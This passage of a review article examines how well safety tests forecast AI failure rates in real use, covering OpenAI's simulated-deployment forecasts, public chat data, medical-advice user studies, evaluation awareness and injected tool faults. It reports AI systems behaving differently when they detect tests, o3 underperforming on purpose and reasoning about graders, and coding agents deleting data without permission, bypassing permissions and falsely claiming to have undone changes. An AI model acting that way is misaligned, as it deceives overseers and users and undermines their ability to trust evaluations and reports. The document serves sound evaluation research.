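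Most of the largest errors came from the software. If the simulation had reproduced the live product perfectly, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the programs that produced the simulated and the live replies. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask. But a random sample of real requests isn't enough to produce a good forecast, since the errors ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 21 even though the sample was the same for every category.

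The real rates also fluctuate while the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the previous model's whole period of use, but now think using only the latest weeks might have worked better.

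Calculator hacking is also the only evidence on whether the audit can find unknown problems. The researchers ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and it found the behaviour, so running it before the real release would have revealed the problem. But they did this after the fact, and calculator hacking was fairly common at the time. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. This conclusion assumes that the audit always detects a problem that occurs at least 10 times, which nobody has tested for subtle problems. OpenAI says the method can't measure known behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace tests for rare disasters.

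### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's next step may depend on hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those calls on live systems, so Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To check the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. When the model inventing the tool replies had no extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model inventing the replies the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

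When GPT-5.4 replayed sessions from its own use, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the model was the same in both.

### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Only OpenAI can sample recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024 with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which users had agreed to let researchers publish. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

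That is a fairly good result for conversations that are two or three years old, and it suggests that realistic requests are informative even when they are out of date. But individual forecasts can be rough. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65.

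WildChat also represents newer uses of AI poorly. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest errors in six categories that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools. By their account, these errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two numbers probably use different kinds of average. The conclusion that WildChat works worse for agents is more believable than the exact size of the gap.

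Another obstacle for outside testers is that they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which some of OpenAI's categories depend on. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

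Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both tests, which ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. By contrast, the rankings from the four agent benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues examined showed no sign of agreement.

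The result is probably the best sign in this research that artificial tests can rank models sensibly. But it comes from comparing two tests, with no production rates from the other companies. Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the model names in the Petri results from the models' release dates, and an OpenAI model judged all the WildChat replies. They also note that Petri's overall score may mostly measure ordinary weaknesses, such as complying too readily, rather than the dangerous behaviour it was designed to find. If so, the tests agree because better models do well on both, as may have happened with the street-scene corruptions.

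### How far to trust the comparison

Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. After seeing them, the researchers found two mistakes in their own figures and corrected both. The p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage, changed at each stage:

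| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One mistake made the converted Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both made the simulation look better, and to their credit, the researchers published the correction. But the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is no longer a proper test of a forecast made in advance, and they say nobody should treat it as confirmation. Only the original forecasts were made before release, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative.

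Another weakness is that the same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all harassment in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high. In April, OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on the hate prompts to grading mistakes on requests for translations of offensive text, which its policies allow. Using one grader is sensible for comparing two methods, because a stricter or more lenient grader would affect both, but it doesn't show that either method predicts how often users are harmed.

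OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison. All four models belong to one family and had broadly the same users. Another company's hard prompts might predict its models' behaviour better or worse.

The study also provides little direct evidence about prompts that people invent from scratch. Challenging Prompts are real conversations, which is why Williams and colleagues consider them a strong example of ordinary safety testing. Invented prompts might predict less well because they look less like real requests. However, a large, carefully written set on extremism, which the study did not test, might have produced some failures to count and could then have shown a change that OpenAI's set missed.

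### Forecasts for later models

Williams and colleagues want developers to treat safety tests as forecasts and publish a scorecard after each release. This proved hard in the next releases. The GPT-5.5 card contained forecasts that OpenAI called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI should have been able to compare them with real use in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but it had changed its simulation so much that it didn't think a fair comparison was possible. It says it will prioritize such checks in future.

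In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family. But the July card reports no significant difference in harassment between the two models when OpenAI simulated both in the same way, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from changes in the measurement.

The July card includes a check on the simulation's realism. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer again in conversations it had already had with users, then compared the results with its real behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. These figures are good, but they exclude any error from changes in what users ask.

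Some evidence from coding agents suggests that a predicted change did occur. OpenAI simulated its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, than with GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the simulated sessions came from employees' work with an early version of Sol, which made the prediction easier than if it had used only the old model's sessions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol.

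Sol could also provide a new test of Challenging Prompts, because those prompts and the simulation gave different forecasts for the model. Sol failed 5.2% of the prompts about sexual content, compared with 5.6% for GPT-5.5, but the simulation predicted that violations in use would rise by 40%. Sol failed 29% of the prompts about gore, up from 20% for GPT-5.5, but the simulation found no significant change. OpenAI could show which forecast was more accurate in each category by publishing both models' production rates, measured with the same grader.

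## Why do AI systems fail at different rates in tests and in use?

A longer catalogue can cover more of the things people ask for, but few test cases imitate the way real users forget to mention things and misread replies. In a randomised study of medical advice, models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Language models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use. This may change their behaviour, but findings conflict on how much and in which direction.

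### Medical advice with and without real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each set of symptoms.

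The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
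| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The models alone failed to name any relevant condition in 5.1% of cases, while people using them failed in more than 65.5%, about 13 times as often. People using the models chose the wrong course of action only about 1.3 times as often as the models alone, because the models alone were already wrong in 43.7% of cases. As with Challenging Prompts, no single multiplier converts the failure rate in tests into the failure rate with users. A different mix of cases can't explain the gap, because everyone worked on the same ten scenarios.

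In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, often because users hadn't told them enough. The users left out some necessary information from their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

Users also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

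Some mistakes were clearly the models' own. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Whether a user's mistake counts as an AI failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as with the airline's reservation tool. A company that sells only the model might not count it as a failure when a patient ignores correct advice. A health service that offers the model to patients should count every wrong decision, and it can't measure those without real users.

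### Did exam questions or simulated users predict the problem?

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as the scenarios they gave to users. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly.

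The researchers also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which reproduced part of the drop from 94.9%. But they chose the best course of action in 57.3% of cases, about as often as the models alone, so they did not reproduce the drop in choosing the best course of action.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When they were 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real users were only 2 to 3 points better. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real users' success. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best course of action or none did. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios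 per model, but they don't support replacing real users with simulated ones.

The study included only three models, so it can't show whether tests rank models correctly. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when tested alone and the best at mentioning them in conversation, but the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

The participants weren't ill, and they may have made less effort than people with real symptoms. The ten scenarios also aren't a random sample of what people ask about, so the results aren't field failure rates. The researchers collected the responses in 2024, and today's models may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines a related problem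 in consumer health AI without human participants, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result.

### How OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.2 recognises tests

A complete, tidy case description differs from what a worried patient would type, and a model can recognise from such differences that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 using real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployments and traditional tests. The traditional tests covered coding, mathematics, research questions, cheating on tasks and scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes.

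They used three measures:

- **Detection:** A separate run of GPT-5.2 reads the whole record of a conversation or task and decides whether it is a test or real use.
- **Stated awareness:** A monitor reads the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked and looks for statements that it is in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- **Metagaming:** A monitor looks for reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the model.

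*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains that metagaming is broader than recognizing a test, because a model can reason about oversight without deciding whether it is being tested. For example, it might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch it disobeying.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
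| Detector labels the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. Metagaming was most common in the alignment tests, at 62 to 76%. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

These results show that traditional tests look very different from ordinary ChatGPT use. They don't show that GPT-5.2 noticed every test while it was working, because the detector received the finished record and a direct question about it. Even in the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated in at most 26.8% of cases that it was being tested.

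The detector mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms were mainly conversations where users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The real conversations included none from Codex, so in the coding tests the detector may partly have been distinguishing programming tasks from chat.

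### Is it the test or the format?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison by including real coding sessions. It asked 12 models to classify 746 records as tests or real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than that developer's older models. Models can therefore recognise tests, but much less reliably than the GPT-5.2 figures suggest.

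*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separated format from purpose by using both benchmark-style and casual prompts for tests and for real use. The best open model tested scored only 0.622 on the same scale, and several that had seemed good at recognising tests fell to about chance, because they had mostly been recognising the format. The distinction between format and purpose matters less for predicting failures alone, since a model that is more careful with exam-style questions will still look safer in an exam-style test.

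Simulated deployments can also contain clues that they are tests. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the model continued its own earlier conversations, but before a release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the replies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model originally wrote a conversation accounted for 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, even after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages.

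This didn't cause an obvious problem when Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behavior. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would say it was being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 2.2. But the two models belong to the same family, and the comparison covers only what the model says.

Models don't always state more awareness of being tested in specially written safety tests than in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar levels in both for a model called Beam, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

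### Recognition matters only if behaviour changes

A model can recognise every test and still fail exactly as often as it does in use. Suppose testers and users make the same requests, and a model's failure rate depends only on whether it treats a request as a test. Then

$$\text{use rate} - \text{test rate} = (R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{use}}) \times (f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{recognised}}).$$

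The model treats a share $R_{\text{test}}$ of requests as tests during testing and a share $R_{\text{use}}$ in real use. It fails at rate $f_{\text{recognised}}$ on those requests and $f_{\text{other}}$ on all others.

Suppose the airline's booking assistant gives false confirmations in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and in 2% of the rest. If it treats 99% of test cases and 5% of real requests as tests, it fails 1.01% of the time in testing and 1.95% in use, almost twice as often. If it treats only 27% of test cases and no real requests as tests, the gap is much smaller, with rates of 1.73% and 2%. If it behaves the same whether or not it treats a case as a test, the rates are equal however many tests it recognises.

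The percentages in this example are close to the detector's and the stated-awareness monitor's results for GPT-5.2. The size of the gap therefore depends on which of these two measures better reflects what affects the model's behaviour, and on how much the behaviour changes. Williams and colleagues used monitors to identify cases where awareness seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions, and found them more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But the monitors relied on the model's written reasoning and did not compare failure rates on matched requests.

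### The case that the change is small

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with and without an added sentence about the situation, and measured how often the models complied.

| Added information | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Models became more cautious whether an added sentence described the prompt as "real" or "graded". The average difference between the two was only one percentage point, and if anything, the models complied slightly more often when they expected a grader. Across four kinds of added wording, only 21 of the 140 effects on individual models were statistically significant. These results give little support to Nayan and colleagues' argument that test results make models look safer than they are.

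Some individual effects were much larger than the averages, though. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points, and one of the sentences in the table lowered another model's compliance by 44 points. Telling a model about a grader is also different from the model inferring that it is in a test.

Other experiments change what a model writes about tests in its reasoning. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserted or removed such statements in open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

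Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. In alignment tests, o3 said it was being tested more often as training went on (20.6% of the time, up from 2%), but in many of these tests it misbehaved about as often as before or more often. If recognising a test reliably made o3 behave well, it should have misbehaved less often, unless the training also made it worse in other ways.

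### The case that the change is large

Some evidence for a large effect comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken particular signals inside a model while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

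We would expect this if Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested. The effect could matter a lot for this model, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that its stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But weakening a signal for suspicious content may also make a model worse at spotting harmful requests, which would increase misbehaviour for a different reason.

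Goodfire, an AI research company, and the UK's AI Security Institute also found that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates measured safety. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the rate of stated awareness roughly doubled between two versions of the open model OLMo that differed only in about three weeks of extra training. A developer could therefore see a safety score improve from one version to the next with no matching improvement in use. This would make it harder to forecast whether failure rates will rise or fall, as well as the rates themselves.

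*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises other studies which found that models refuse more often when they say they are being tested. This may be partly because models are most likely to mention a test when a request is blatantly harmful, and they would refuse many such requests anyway. Abdelnabi and Salem avoided this problem by steering models towards or away from test awareness. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

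The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Nayan and colleagues gave short harmful requests to fairly small open models, which are often poor at recognising tests. Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable. The small average effect in the smaller models is therefore only weak evidence that the effect is small in the most capable models. The Sonnet result, however, doesn't show that a similar gap exists for ordinary requests.

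### Tests can also make a model look worse

A model that recognises a test may behave badly because it treats its actions as having no real consequences, or it may underperform on purpose. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Between the end of capability training and the released version of o3, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Few real users would give the model this reason to underperform, so its failure rate could easily be higher in this test than in use.

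In another test, which checked whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight.

This uncertainty makes it risky to correct a score by discarding the cases in which a model mentions a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that each of six open models has an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which replies would show it. The signal is also an uncertain measure of awareness, because larger models can appear either more or less aware than smaller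 ones depending on how researchers word the prompts used to find it (*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, 2026).

Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model because too many of its outputs referred to being tested. That was reasonable, but a low rate of such statements wouldn't have shown that the results were valid. A developer can get more direct evidence by taking a random sample of real requests, rewriting each in the style of its usual tests, and comparing the failure rates on the two versions. This measures the effect of the test format even if nobody knows whether the model detected it.

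## What do injected tool faults reveal about AI agents in production?

An agent's reliability depends partly on its tools, which can be slow, return errors or give wrong answers. Researchers test how agents cope by corrupting the messages between an agent and its tools. They found that agents often act on false information without checking it, sometimes after seeing evidence against it. But none of the four main studies took its fault frequencies from production logs or compared its results with failures in real use. Reports on deployed agents also describe many failures that didn't start with a faulty tool.

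### How a fault gets between an agent and its tools

To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and supplies details such as a reservation number. Ordinary software sends the request to the tool and returns the reply to the model, which then decides what to do next. A tester can insert a small program, called a proxy, between the agent and the tool. The proxy looks like the tool to the agent and like the agent to the tool, so the tester doesn't have to change either.

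The proxy can imitate several faults:

- **Timeout:** It delays the reply until the agent's software stops waiting.
- **Error message:** It returns an error instead of a result.
- **Malformed reply:** It returns text where the agent expects a number, for example.
- **Wrong value:** It returns a normal-looking reply with a false date or price.
- **False success message:** It blocks a change but reports that the change went through.

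*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* calls a failure loud if the agent can see from the tool's reply that something went wrong, as with an error message, and quiet if the agent has to infer the problem, as with a wrong value.

Quiet failures seem to be a harder problem than crashes. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios using 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong tool reply rather than crashing. The paper's software records a normal run and then repeats it with a fault in one of the replies, so a developer can add a safeguard and test it against exactly the same fault.

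A planned fault doesn't always reach the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a fault occurs only when the agent makes a suitable tool call in the second half of the conversation. A timeout can affect any tool, and timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials where one was planned. Removing a particular tool had an effect in only 71%, because in the other trials the agent didn't call that tool again. Two agents with the same list of planned faults may therefore encounter different faults.

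A proxy can reproduce the unsaved booking from the earlier airline example by blocking the change and returning "status: success". The agent may then tell the customer that her flight has changed without ever checking the reservation, or check only after telling her and find the old date. It may also check first, see the old date, and still tell her that the flight has changed. A test that records only whether the agent made the false claim gives the same result in all three cases.

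### Where the faults came from

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, chose the fault types and their frequencies by hand. In the main setting, 17.5% of tool calls had a fault. Half of the faults were timeouts or temporary refusals because of too many requests, and the rest were incomplete, outdated or wrongly structured replies. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o attempted 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight, in a total of 1,280 runs. (The manuscript gives its date as January 2025 but appeared in January 2026, when both models were already old.)

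Gupta used 320 of these runs to compare types of fault, with 80 runs for each type. Agents succeeded in 79 runs (98.75%) when the only faults were timeouts and in 75 (93.75%) when the only faults were rate-limit errors. Gupta concludes that rate-limit errors do the most harm, but a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

Gupta also advises developers to expect 70 to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the study has no field data to support this estimate. Its fault frequencies didn't come from production logs, and Gupta didn't compare the results with any agent's failures in production.

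In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to use a more realistic mix of faults for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. Much as Duraes and Madeira had based injected bugs on published corrections, they collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public MCP software repositories. GPT-4o then classified the failures described in these discussions. Error messages made up 71% of the resulting mix, wrong or malformed replies 19%, and delays or missing replies 10%. Permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone fixes them, made up 91% of the mix.

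The researchers tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in 1,350 runs, 450 of which used this mix of faults. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. The agents still finished 93% of the runs that had faults, so they mostly gave poor answers rather than none.

This mix comes from real bug reports, not production logs. Iannillo and colleagues point out that people report persistent bugs more often than brief problems, so they describe the mix as a stress test rather than a set of operational failure rates. They also didn't check their results against field failures.

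The mix of faults changed again during the experiment. Brief or intermittent faults should have made up almost 9% of selections, but they accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults that agents encountered. Permanent wrong-value faults made up 12.5% of the planned mix but 29% of the faults encountered. One reason is that agents kept calling tools that appeared to work and received another wrong value each time.

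A company whose tool faults are mostly brief can't use importance weighting to correct the MCP result, because nine faults are too few to show how agents cope with brief ones. It also shouldn't expect its agent's score to fall by 60%. Gupta's agents succeeded in almost every run when the only faults were temporary timeouts, although those runs used different models and tasks.

Another problem with the MCP study is that its scoring can reward guessing. One agent scored zero after it said it couldn't use its map tool and offered to try another approach. Another scored 9.3 for task completion after it converted units from memory without calling the tool it was supposed to use. Many companies would prefer an agent that admits a problem to one that guesses.

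### When the agent doesn't know whether an action happened

A tool can also carry out an action without the agent finding out. Suppose the airline's tool changes a customer's flight and charges a fee, but the confirmation gets lost. The customer may pay twice if the agent tries again, but if the agent assumes the first attempt worked, it will sometimes be wrong.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested software safeguards for this situation. Idempotency means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once, usually because the tool recognises the request's identifier and ignores the copy. Xu defined ten classes of fault, including a crash just after the tool has acted. The trials used 96 recorded responses from two models to 24 invented cases. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, more than half of them with no injected fault.

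In 200 trials that involved a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler systems repeated the action in 117, while the system with all the safeguards never did. Xu then switched off the step that checks with the tool after a crash. The system still didn't repeat any actions, but in all 100 of the relevant crash trials it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A test that counts only repeated actions would miss this problem.

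The duplicate rate also depends on which actions the tester includes. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change that the tool accepts only from a particular starting state, because the first attempt had already changed that state. The overall duplicate rate was 66% because about two thirds of the trials used alerts or ticket updates, and it would have been zero if all of them had used state-dependent changes.

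No model ran during these trials, so they test the software around the model rather than the model's judgement. Xu set the fault frequencies in the test plan rather than taking them from production logs. Xu did not compare the results with field failures and says the study doesn't establish real outage rates or reliability in live use.

### Why one failure score mixes different failures

He et al. designed SSCBench to find out what evidence an agent had seen when it relied on a false reply. They tested five agents, based on models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, in 1,191 runs with faults. The tasks came from simulated airline and retail services, and an agent faced a fault only in tasks it had already completed without one. The main results below use only the first run for each combination of agent and case.

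| Fault | False information | Runs that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | The return flight has an earlier date | 149 of 149 |
| Payment source | The payment has the wrong category | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | An ordered product has the wrong option | 47 of 58 |
| False success | The tool confirms a change that it didn't make | 101 of 141 |

The agent could have caught every error before using the false information. With the return-date fault, the reply still contained the correct outbound flight, so the agent could have noticed that the customer would return before leaving. The agent made the mistake in all 149 runs.

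With a false success message, the agent has to look up the reservation to find the error. The next table separates these runs by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation. (The totals follow from the percentages that He and colleagues give for each agent.)

| When the agent saw the contradicting evidence | Runs | Runs that accepted the false information |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
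| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The agent accepted the false information in 101 runs, and in 44 of these it saw contradicting evidence at some point. It saw that evidence before first using the false information in only 17 runs. In the other 27 it saw the evidence only afterwards, so it would be misleading to say that the agent ignored the evidence in all 44.

The overall failure score is 72%, but a developer would also need to know what caused the failures. In 17 runs, the agent had already seen the correct reservation, so the problem is how it uses evidence. In 27 runs, it checked too late, and the developer could make it check before replying. In the other 57, it never checked.

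For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same score. Both accepted the false success message in every run (30 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25 for GPT-5.6 Terra). DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation, while GPT-5.6 Terra saw it in 22 runs but had already used the false information in 20 of them.

The consequences for customers can differ too. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came in time, it still did. An airline that counts customers who leave with false information would therefore count most of the 17 runs but hardly any of the 27. (Withdrawing the claim doesn't move the flight, so the customer may still need help.)

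The failure score also depends on the tool's interface. When He and colleagues repeated 115 runs without a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent accepted the false information rose from 76 to all 115. An airline whose interface lacks such a cue could therefore have many more failures than the original test suggests, even with the same agent and the same fault.

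Automated graders missed some of these failures. One grader, based on a diagnostic tool called AgentRx, detected 93% of the runs in which the agent accepted false information after seeing contradicting evidence, but only 9% of those in which the evidence never appeared. A company that uses a similar grader on its production logs might miss the second kind of failure too, because the record of the conversation contains nothing that contradicts the false information.

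SSCBench's cases come from benchmark tasks, not production logs. He and colleagues didn't check their results against field failures, and they say their rates apply to the settings they tested, not to tool-using agents in general.

### What goes wrong in deployed agents

Users of coding agents often report problems that tool-fault tests don't cover. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 reports on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss bugs. They confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary work and rated 326 of them as high or critical in severity. Most often, the agents broke explicit instructions, destroyed code or data, bypassed permissions or misled users about what they had done.

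One user told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. The customer in the airline example also receives a false report, but there a tool misled the agent, while here the user blames the agent itself. Another agent set up a needlessly expensive database, which the user discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill. An agent could handle every injected tool fault correctly and still make either mistake.

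We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures users didn't report. People are also more likely to report serious problems, so the 60% rated high or critical may be higher than the share among all failures.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one system in more detail, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that automated checks had missed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In four of them, the language model turned faulty input into a false but plausible message. For example, an error page got into the assistant's data, and the model wrote an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests with corrupted tool replies could plausibly reveal this kind of failure.

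The largest group, with eight incidents, involved malfunctioning monitoring tools or skipped deployment steps. Skipped steps, like the omitted antibiotic doses, are easy to leave off a list of failures.

Wu's system had 4,286 automated tests, but people discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at its output. Wu also reports that a separate set of checks had prevented none of 15 audited incidents, though it blocked 87% from recurring. That none were prevented is less surprising given that the study included only failures that reached production, which excluded any the checks had stopped. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents with an AI assistant, without independent reviewers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

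Other failures can come from the platform an agent runs on. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns can break agents that otherwise work correctly. Xu's trials include crashes and pauses, but the faults in ReliabilityBench, the MCP study and SSCBench affect only tool calls and their replies.

A deployed agent can also perform unevenly without any fault. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) asked a financial institution's digital receptionist 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores on 14 questions differed between languages, in one case by 9 points. This was a small pilot by a technology company, and the questions came from the test designer, so it doesn't show how often real visitors received poor answers.

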